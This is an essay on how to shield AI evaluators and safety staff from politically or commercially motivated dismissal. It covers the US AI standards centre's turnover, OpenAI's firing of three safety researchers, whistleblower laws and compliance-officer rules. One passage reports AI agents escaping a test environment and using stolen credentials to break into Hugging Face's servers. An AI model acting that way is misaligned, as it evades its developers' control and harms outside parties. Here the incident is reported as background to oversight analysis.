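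That month Trump announced plans to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation, according to Lawfare. Probation at US agencies typically lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were still in that period, according to Fortune (2025). Employees on probation have few rights of appeal, so the government could have dismissed most of the institute's staff without accusing anyone of anything. Any new AI evaluation institute that hires under similar rules will be vulnerable in the same way for its first year or so.

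The institute survived but has since lost people, though nobody seems to have published a count. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it as still testing models, with some of the strongest technical staff in Washington.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST and was to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

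By October 2026, NIST's AI centre had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", the President's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks almost word for word as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". When Hungary replaced its data protection office with a new one that had the same tasks, the EU's Court of Justice held that the old supervisor should have been allowed to finish his term. That reasoning would not protect the head of the American centre, who has no fixed term.

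### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it named Chris Fall instead. Accounts differ on whether Burns had already started, who decided against him, and why.

The department says Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when it selected someone else. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that an unnamed official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to "move in a different direction". Her article originally stated that Burns would leave the centre, but the outlet later removed this, which fits the department's claim that he had not fully joined.

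According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also attributes the decision to the White House, four days into Burns's tenure, and cites the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic as part of the explanation. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk".

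These accounts don't necessarily conflict. People sometimes start work before their paperwork is complete, and the department may have changed direction because the White House told it to. The department didn't argue that a director who has just left an AI company may go easy on its models, or seem to, though that would have been a reasonable argument against Burns. "A different direction" is too vague to check against the facts, so this looks more like an open removal without a stated cause than a removal on a pretext.

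A finding probably didn't provoke it either, because Burns had hardly had time to produce one. If the Post is right, the reason was his previous employer. That would still worry other evaluators, since many of the people who can test the most advanced models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

### Chris Fall's resignation

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned from the centre on 20 July 2026, after three months. Named Commerce Department spokespeople confirmed his resignation, so his exit is better documented than Burns's, but they gave no reason, and a spokesperson for Trump declined to comment, according to Quartz. Johnson also reported, in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, that the department gave no details of the circumstances.

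An unnamed Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant the appointment to be temporary. In April, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" without saying that the job was temporary, though employers don't always disclose such plans.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick in August asking him to justify both departures. Khanna (2026) cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both men, but wrote elsewhere in the letter that Fall had resigned. News reports of Fall's exit also describe a resignation, though nobody has publicly established why he left.

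### Who leads the centre now?

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became director of NIST on 30 June 2026, after Senate confirmation. He has also been the centre's acting director since Fall resigned. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The centre still had none on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

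Raman may have less control than his title suggests. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

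All of this comes from anonymous sources, but they include a White House official who defended the plan, which makes the account more believable than if only opponents had leaked it. That official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to the people who make AI policy.

Moving closer to the White House might give the centre more attention and more money. When the government used export controls to block two Anthropic models in 2026, the centre seems to have tested at least one of them only days earlier, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. Critics told the Associated Press, however, that the move could also make it easier for officials to alter or mute a finding that the technology industry dislikes. The EU's Court of Justice objected to a similar arrangement in Poland, where rail accident investigators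 answered to the minister who controlled the track company.

### What the centre may publish

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It gave the work to the Treasury and two security agencies, and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order.

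Objections came from both parties. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, accepted the security concerns but asked Kratsios and Cairncross to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and alert American businesses to unsafe Chinese models.

The centre has continued to publish some research, although the Associated Press wrote in November that it had stopped. NIST's list of publications includes several later items, among them a draft evaluation guideline open for comment until February 2027. The centre also assessed three Chinese models released after the reported order: GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and, with its British counterpart, Kimi K3. The list includes no comparable assessment of an American model from the same months. Khanna complained more narrowly that the centre no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship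 in Chinese models, although the administration had asked for such evaluations in its own AI plan.

Security could explain much of this. A detailed public report on an unreleased American model's hacking ability might help attackers, while anyone can already download and test the Chinese models. But the public now learns more from the centre about foreign models than about the American ones that far more Americans use, and a gag like this is also a form of indirect removal.

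In another case, the centre announced on 5 May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to submit new models for testing before release. The details disappeared from its website later that month, and Quartz reported that nobody had publicly explained why.

### Shira Perlmutter and the report on AI training

Shira Perlmutter had been Register of Copyrights, the head of the US Copyright Office, since 2020. The Register advises Congress on questions that matter a great deal to AI companies, though she does not test models. On Friday 9 May 2025, Perlmutter's office released an advance version of a report on training AI with copyrighted works. The office concluded that some training is fair use, meaning lawful without the owner's permission, but that some commercial training is not, especially where a company obtains the works illegally and its model produces content that competes with them.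 The next day, the White House emailed Perlmutter to say that her position was terminated.

The email dismissing Perlmutter gave no reason. Joseph Morelle, a senior House Democrat, said it was surely no coincidence that Trump acted so soon after the report. The timing is suspicious, but Trump may already have intended to replace Perlmutter. He had dismissed her superior, Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, on 8 May, the day before the report came out. The Copyright Office may even have hurried the report out because it expected new leadership, in which case the threat of dismissal caused the release. The dates don't show whether the decision to dismiss Perlmutter came before the report's release, but internal emails could.

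Perlmutter's lawsuit, *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, depends mainly on who had the power to dismiss her. Under the statute, the Librarian appoints the Register, with no set term or listed grounds for removal, so a lawful Librarian could probably dismiss her at will. She argues that the President could not dismiss her himself and had no authority to make Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, acting Librarian.

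A district judge refused to reinstate her during the case because she had not shown irreparable harm, which is also why the inspectors general were not reinstated. In September 2025 an appeals court voted two to one to let her return to work while she appealed. The majority thought Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful and was troubled by her claim that the President had interfered with an official whose job was to advise Congress. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend this order, and in January 2026 the Court put off ruling until it had decided the cases of Rebecca Slaughter and Lisa Cook.

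The *Slaughter* ruling helps the government because the Copyright Office makes rules and registers claims as well as giving advice, and a court could call that executive power. But the ruling did not settle who may serve as acting Librarian. Perlmutter returned to work without proving why the White House dismissed her, helped by a statute that gave a particular official power over her job and by doubt about whether that official had used it.

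### How secure are the heads of the US, UK and EU bodies?

No statute defines the duties of the American centre, according to Transformer. The Commerce Department could therefore rename it and change its director twice in three months without asking Congress.

The UK's AI Security Institute is much better funded than the American centre. The Associated Press put the centre's $10 million a year at about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer also counted a federal loan that brought the centre to about $15 million for the year, and put the British budget at almost six times the American one. The British institute has more than three times the staff, and companies credit it in their safety documents with finding flaws in their models. But the British government also created it without a statute, as part of its science department. Its staff are civil servants, who can challenge an unfair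 dismissal before an employment tribunal once they qualify, but that would not help them if a minister closed the institute.

The institute is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser too, and in September 2025 a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. Leung's second job gives the institute influence that its American counterpart lacks, but could also make it awkward for her to publish a result that embarrasses the prime minister.

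The EU AI Office has the firmest legal basis of the three, because the EU's AI Act gives it duties that the European Commission cannot simply drop. But it is part of the Commission and not independent of it. EU staff rules protect officials from arbitrary dismissal and let them go to court, but they also allow the Commission to move a senior official to another post or retire one early "in the interests of the service".

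| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Commerce Department decision | Government decision | Commission decision, with duties in the AI Act |
| Who chooses the head | Commerce Department | Science department | European Commission |
| Fixed term in statute | None | None | None |
| Grounds for removing the head | None specific to the post | General employment law | EU staff rules, which also allow transfer or early retirement |
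| Who controls the budget | Congress, through NIST | Science department | EU lawmakers, through the Commission |
| Who controls publication | Commerce Department and, reportedly, the White House | Science department | European Commission |

The AI Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who can formally alert the AI Office if they think a model poses a risk across the EU. They must be independent of AI companies and may not take instructions from anyone. But the Commission selects them for two-year terms and decides whether to renew them, which is the weakness Hungary pointed out in its own defence.

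None of the three heads has both a fixed term and a closed list of grounds for removal, although central bank governors in the EU have had both for decades. Governments set up the AI bodies quickly and mostly to give advice, which may be why nobody thought to protect their heads.

### What the bills before Congress would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write the American centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. It would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the centre from political influence. The Act would make the centre harder to close, but if it fixed only the centre's duties and budget, a Commerce Secretary could still replace the director every three months.

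A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license the organisations that audit AI models. As of July 2026 its sponsors had not introduced it. Licensing would give the centre more authority but, after *Slaughter*, would make its head harder to protect from dismissal.

Three other proposals would each create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft. None was law on 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Because each regulator could block models, a rule that its head can be fired only for cause would very likely fail in court. Congress has more room to protect the staff who run the tests, though how much depends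 on the pending cases about inferior officers.

The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Such an evaluator could upset both the government, which could reassign them, and the company, which could complain about their conduct or make it hard for them to access the model. Either could justify this by citing a security breach, and outsiders would find the claim hard to check because the evidence would be confidential.

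Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that under this draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite a part that would override some state laws. Evaluators could not lose a licence for reporting bad news, but if the company being tested chooses and pays its evaluator, it could hire a different one next time without giving a reason.

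## Can an AI company dismiss safety researchers for what they disclose?

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext, and that OpenAI punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. American companies can dismiss most employees at will, so to challenge their dismissal, the three would need a law that forbids firing them for the reason they allege. Recent AI laws protect some disclosures, but mainly those made to a government or inside the company, and much of this dispute concerns a private evaluator.

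### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, in search of information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, and let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine its internal records. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says their report, published in late August, shed light on the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. The investigators called their work "brief".

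Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Balesni also worked on the investigation and was trying to get AI companies to agree on limits that would keep their models monitorable, meaning people can still detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out. Wang, who had earlier led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use.

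Two events in September may bear on the dismissals. On the 1st, The Information published an article, using material that had evidently been leaked, about worries that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, was harder to monitor. On the 12th, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

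A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to three bodies that oversee safety at the company: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to evaluators, preserve the monitorability of its models and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They wrote that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, everyone left at OpenAI would be "guessing where the line is".

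### The two accounts

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it wrote that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported. It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once. It also shared an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns".

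OpenAI has not said publicly which policies they broke or what information they mishandled. An employer can have good reasons to withhold these details, since publishing them might expose it to a defamation claim or reveal the information it wanted to protect. But without the details, nobody outside the company can check the charge.

The researchers have been more specific. What they say OpenAI told them differs from person to person.

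| | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, with an implication that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared intellectual property. He removed sensitive details from documents, and his superiors knew about the work |
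| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to end the access, opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

They also deny being the source of The Information's article. They wrote that colleagues had been repeating a rumour about a shared memo to the board, an allegation OpenAI had never put to them.

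OpenAI has not publicly denied that Korbak was supposed to talk to METR, and Wang admits that she opened the email. The two sides dispute whether any of this broke a rule and whether it was the reason for the dismissals.

METR's role in OpenAI's account of the firings is unclear. Korbak says the only reason he heard was his contact with METR. Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the firings to METR. But the company told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which seems to imply that some of it involved that work. These accounts might be consistent if whoever dismissed Korbak mentioned only part of the case against him.

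METR declined to comment on the firings. It must know what Korbak sent it, so it could probably clarify a lot. But evaluators depend on companies for access and often promise them confidentiality, so METR's silence is poor evidence for either side.

### What would separate a breach from a pretext?

A review should start with how the rules were worded on the day each message was sent. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter describes policies "being developed in real time" because no company had faced such an investigation before. Both could be true if an old, clear rule on confidential information stayed in force while people improvised around it. A written instruction to clear every document with a lawyer would help OpenAI's case a lot, while one to give METR whatever it needed would help Korbak's.

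How OpenAI's staff dealt with evaluators in earlier projects also matters. If colleagues had routinely sent METR similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI either changed the rule without warning or applied it selectively.

Balesni's case may depend on who approved what. He says he coordinated with board members and senior executives and kept his managers informed. An email approving a particular document before he sent it would nearly settle the matter. General support for the project would be weaker evidence, since an executive can want an agreement with rival companies without wanting them to read a given memo.

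The best comparison for Wang is with employees outside the safety teams. Recruiters and assistants often have access to an executive's inbox, and some of them must have kept it too long. If OpenAI only warned them, her dismissal looks suspicious, unless she did something else she hasn't mentioned. Email logs and her requests to the IT department should show how many messages she opened and when she reported her access.

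It would also help to know how the investigation began. If OpenAI checked everyone with access to the information leaked in September and found three unrelated breaches, that was ordinary security work. If somebody chose three outspoken researchers and searched their records until they found a fault in each, the investigation was much more like the forty searches of the fictional director's past.

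A neutral fact-finder could read all these records without publishing them. The board's Safety and Security Committee is the most natural candidate, and the three wrote to it. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. It is unclear whether firing a safety researcher counts as such a decision.

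There is no public sign that the Committee has reviewed the dismissals, or that any of the three had sued by early December. Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight exists.

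### OpenAI's earlier disputes

In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future superhuman AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that the stated reason was leaking. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was not clear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner later said in an interview that he had removed sensitive details from a safety document and sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which he said was normal at the company. OpenAI denied that the concerns he had raised led to his dismissal.

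His story closely resembles Balesni's. OpenAI may make the same accusation when a safety researcher becomes a nuisance. Or staff may have known since 2024 that they could be fired for sharing documents with outsiders, which would weaken the claim that the rules changed suddenly in 2026.

Journalists also discovered in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The company apologised and released former employees from the promise. That summer, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) wrote in a letter that the public needed to be able to trust OpenAI's "employment practices", among other things. Under the old terms, the people who wrote the letter of October 2026 might have lost a great deal of money.

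### Which laws protect AI whistleblowers?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the law that best fits their case, assuming the three worked in the state, where OpenAI has its headquarters. It covers employees of companies that train the largest AI models, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. All three probably qualify, but a contractor, or an engineer on another team who came across the same danger, probably would not.

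The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's transparency rules for frontier AI, or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles both, but a researcher would still have to explain why it showed a risk of harm on that scale.

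Such an employee may report the problem to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. If the employee sues, the contributing-factor test applies, which puts the heavier burden on the company.

SB 53's rules on interim relief are unusually favorable to employees. A court may grant relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. It must consider the chilling effect on other employees, and the order stays in force during an appeal. The dismissed inspectors general, by contrast, had to show irreparable harm to themselves.

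California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, has the same burdens of proof. It covers employees in general, even when disclosure is part of their job. But it protects them only if they reasonably suspect a breach of law and report it to a public body or to someone suitable inside the company.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it has no whistleblower section. Employees there rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which also covers former employees and some contractors. It protects people who tell a supervisor or a public body about a suspected breach of law, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, though they must usually try to tell a supervisor before going to a public body. The burden of proof is less favourable to employees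 than in California. The employer has a defence if it acted on other grounds, and federal judges have often applied the three-step test from discrimination law, which requires the employee to prove the employer's real reason.

At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress does not seem to have passed it, and the bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027. It would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry who report a breach of federal law, a security flaw that might let somebody steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company who supervise them or can deal with the problem. This bill too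 would use the contributing-factor test.

The European Union goes furthest in shifting the burden of proof to the employer. Since 2 August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act. The Directive covers workers, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff who have reasonable grounds to believe what they report. They may report within the company or to a public authority. They may also go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or at once if the public is in imminent danger or there is a real risk that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered some harm at work, the court presumes, without evidence of a connection, that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to prove otherwise. But member states apply the Directive through their own laws, so it would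 help a researcher in Dublin much more than one in San Francisco.

### Does telling a private evaluator count?

None of these laws lists private evaluators among those an employee may safely tell. METR, for example, is not an attorney general, a federal authority or a public body. Its staff are not covered employees of OpenAI and have no authority over the company's researchers.

A lawyer for Korbak could argue that telling METR was an internal report because OpenAI had given METR the job of investigating. That argument would probably fail under SB 53, which requires the colleague who investigates to be an employee. It might do better under the federal bill, which refers to people working for the employer and could arguably include an invited investigator. But an evaluator that took OpenAI's instructions would hardly be independent, and independence is the reason for inviting one.

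An older case suggests that judges will read such lists strictly. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors of its financial controls after they told a Seattle newspaper about problems with that work. The auditors relied on a federal law that protects employees of publicly traded companies when they report to federal agencies, Congress or supervisors. They argued that a newspaper article could bring the information to the government. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled against them because the law lists the permitted recipients and the press is not among them. METR is in a better position than a newspaper because OpenAI invited it in, but the court based its decision on the list, not on how respectable the recipient was.

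The federal law on trade secrets doesn't help either. It grants immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. So a researcher could show a document to a lawyer, but showing it to a safety expert, who would understand it better, might be risky.

The European Directive offers a possible solution because it lets an outside organisation run a company's internal reporting channel. If an AI company appointed an evaluator to run that channel, telling the evaluator would count as an internal report. Otherwise, a confidential conversation with an evaluator is probably neither an internal report nor a public disclosure, since the information does not enter the public domain. An employee who had grounds to go public could then be safer doing so than speaking in confidence to an evaluator such as METR.

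This problem mostly disappears with government evaluators. If a federal evaluator worked inside OpenAI, as the SAFE AI Act would require, SB 53 would protect a covered employee who reported a qualifying danger to that evaluator, because the report would go to a federal authority. The same report to METR would not be protected.

Safety researchers often tell both their managers and an outside evaluator about the same problem. The law may protect what they tell their managers but not what they tell the evaluator. A company that resented the internal report could therefore dismiss the researcher for talking to the evaluator. That reason would sound lawful, and the company would not have to invent anything because the conversation took place.

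Korbak could still win in California if he had warned a manager about a danger that SB 53 covers and could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove clearly that it would have fired him for his messages to METR alone. There is no public evidence that he gave such a warning or that it played a part. Anyone in his position would be wise to raise a concern with a manager in writing, as well as with the evaluator.

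Companies have reasonable objections to protecting every disclosure to an evaluator. Evaluators work with several competing laboratories and hire people from them, and METR's security may be weaker than OpenAI's. If anyone could call themselves an evaluator, a researcher could hand trade secrets to a friend at a rival company. A legislature could address much of this concern by protecting disclosures only to evaluators that a public body has approved or the company has given access. It could also limit the protection to safety information and require the evaluator to keep it confidential.

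### The evaluators OpenAI let in afterwards

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four outside groups that will work with the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it. This is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI fired Korbak to get rid of METR, although the company may have kept METR partly because the firings attracted so much attention.

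Their other fear, that access would be narrower, has more support. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks, OpenAI must approve each of them, and they may not publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of groups and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but thinks the company is retreating from Altman's pledge.

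Some of the terms do make it harder to suppress a finding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which requests for access the company refused, and will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, to which it can also take disputes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) strongly emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the limits on its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

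These terms mostly protect the evaluator and the report. They protect employees who talk to the evaluators less well. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a sensible guard against rumour, since an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that somebody talked, and on a small team it may not be hard to work out who.

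A company could reduce this danger without waiting for legislation. Its agreement with an evaluator could state which subjects employees may discuss, and its employment contracts could promise not to punish anyone who answers the evaluator's questions honestly on those subjects. The promise would protect employees better if someone other than their managers, such as a board committee, had to approve any dismissal that followed. If OpenAI's charges are true, written rules would also have helped the company in October, because it could have cited the rule that Korbak broke.

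## Which dismissal rules for compliance officers would suit AI safety officers?

Other industries already employ people to tell a company things it would rather not hear. Investment funds have compliance chiefs, banks have risk chiefs, many European companies have data protection officers, and French employers have occupational physicians. Lawmakers have made these people harder to dismiss by giving the decision to the board, limiting the permitted reasons, or requiring a public official's permission. Many of these rules can prevent a dismissal, whereas whistleblower laws mostly help after one.

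### Approval by the board

American investment funds typically have no employees. A separate company, the adviser, runs each fund, and a board of directors oversees the adviser on behalf of investors. In 2003 investigators found that some advisers had let favoured clients trade in ways that harmed a fund's other investors, despite warnings from compliance staff. Those staff worked for the advisers, whose executives overruled them, and some may have had no access to the funds' directors. This account comes from *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, in which the SEC, the US markets regulator, adopted rule 38a-1.

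The rule has applied since October 2004 and requires each fund to have one chief compliance officer. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), the officer's appointment, pay and removal all require approval from the board, including a majority of the independent directors. The officer sends the board a written report every year and meets the independent directors at least once a year without managers present. The rule also forbids the adviser and the fund's staff to coerce or mislead the officer.

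The fund rule's requirement for a majority of independent directors makes it harder for executives to remove a compliance chief. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has a similar rule for dealers in certain derivatives, but it requires only a majority of the whole board to approve the removal. On a board of three executives and six independent directors, the executives would need to win over two independent directors under the dealers' rule, but four under the fund rule.

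The rule changes who decides whether to remove a fund's compliance chief, but it provides no for-cause protection, because the board doesn't need a reason. The rule also gives the officer a motive to report violations to the directors. The SEC pointed out that an officer who hid a serious violation from them would risk losing the job, and that another board would be unlikely to approve that officer.

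Some fund advisers wanted to keep several compliance managers at different companies and drop the board's approval. The SEC refused because that arrangement had kept directors from hearing about problems. But it let the adviser go on employing the chief compliance officer. It reasoned that an outsider would depend on information filtered through the adviser's managers, who would be unlikely to consult one before making a decision. The officer may therefore still hope for a promotion from the adviser they are supposed to scrutinize.

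There is little evidence on whether the rule protects honest officers from dismissal. The Independent Directors Council's *Board Oversight of Fund Compliance*, written after several years of experience, counts the compliance chief among the rule's most important additions. But the Council represents the directors who gained the power, and their approval doesn't show that fewer officers lose their jobs for reporting bad news.

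The European Union has a comparable rule for banks. Under Article 76 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from "the management body in its supervisory function", meaning the directors who oversee the executives. The head of risk management must also be able to go directly to these directors, and the European Banking Authority interprets the directive as allowing risk staff to warn them independently of senior management. Like the fund rule, Article 76 lists no grounds for removal.

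The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, recommended in 2015 that a bank publicly disclose its risk chief's removal and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A bank can easily publish a bland statement that the chief is leaving for new opportunities, but misleading a supervisor who can ask for the files is riskier.

### Limits on the permitted reasons

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some companies to appoint a data protection officer, who checks how they handle personal data. Under Article 38(3), a company may not tell the officer how to do this work, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks". The article rules out only that reason for dismissal or penalties, so a company that resents an audit can cite another, such as a reorganisation.

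German law makes it harder for a company to save up an old fault and use it to dismiss an officer after a critical report. If a company must appoint an officer, it can dismiss that person only for "just cause", meaning facts so serious that the company cannot reasonably be expected to keep employing the officer even until a normal notice period ends. This protection lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role. The civil code also requires the employer to act within two weeks of learning the facts, although the English versions of the EU judgments garble this point.

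The German rule blocked a dismissal based on a reorganisation in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). LH, the company's head of legal affairs, had been its data protection officer for five months when it gave her notice, saying it would outsource both functions. German courts held the dismissal invalid because a restructuring was not just cause. The EU's Court of Justice then ruled that a country may protect these officers more strongly than the GDPR does. As in the case of Hungary's data protection supervisor, nobody had to prove that the reorganisation was a pretext.

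In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that national law may not keep a data protection officer in post if a conflict of interests prevents the officer from working independently. FC was X-FAB's data protection officer and also chaired its works council, the body that represents employees. The company removed him as data protection officer in December 2017 at the request of the regional data protection authority, and later argued that the two roles conflicted. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled for the company in June 2023.

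This limit is sensible, but a company could abuse it by giving an officer a second job and later dismissing them over the conflict. A rule for AI safety officers could prevent this by letting the officer give up the second job instead.

A government can also weaken this protection by requiring fewer companies to appoint an officer, without changing the definition of just cause. German companies must currently appoint one if at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer. A draft law of 27 November 2026 would abolish this duty and leave only the narrower one in the GDPR. According to de lege data's *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), a post on a German law blog, from 2028 officers whose appointment EU law does not require would lose their special protection from dismissal, with no transitional rule. The change is in a bill about administrative procedure, and the interior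 ministry's announcement of the bill does not mention it.

The government wants to reduce bureaucracy, and nothing suggests that it is targeting troublesome officers. The officers' professional association, BvD, objected when federal and state leaders agreed on the change a year earlier. Its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) argues that companies will keep the same legal duties and spend more on lawyers. The association has an interest in the outcome, but it is right about the duties.

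### Permission from a public official

French occupational physicians advise on whether work is harming employees' health. An employer can dismiss one only if the labour inspector, a public official, authorises it after hearing from a medical inspector, according to French Business Law's *Article L4623-5 of the French Labour Code*. The employer must first consult a staff committee or, at some services shared by several companies, the board, which hears the physician before giving its opinion.

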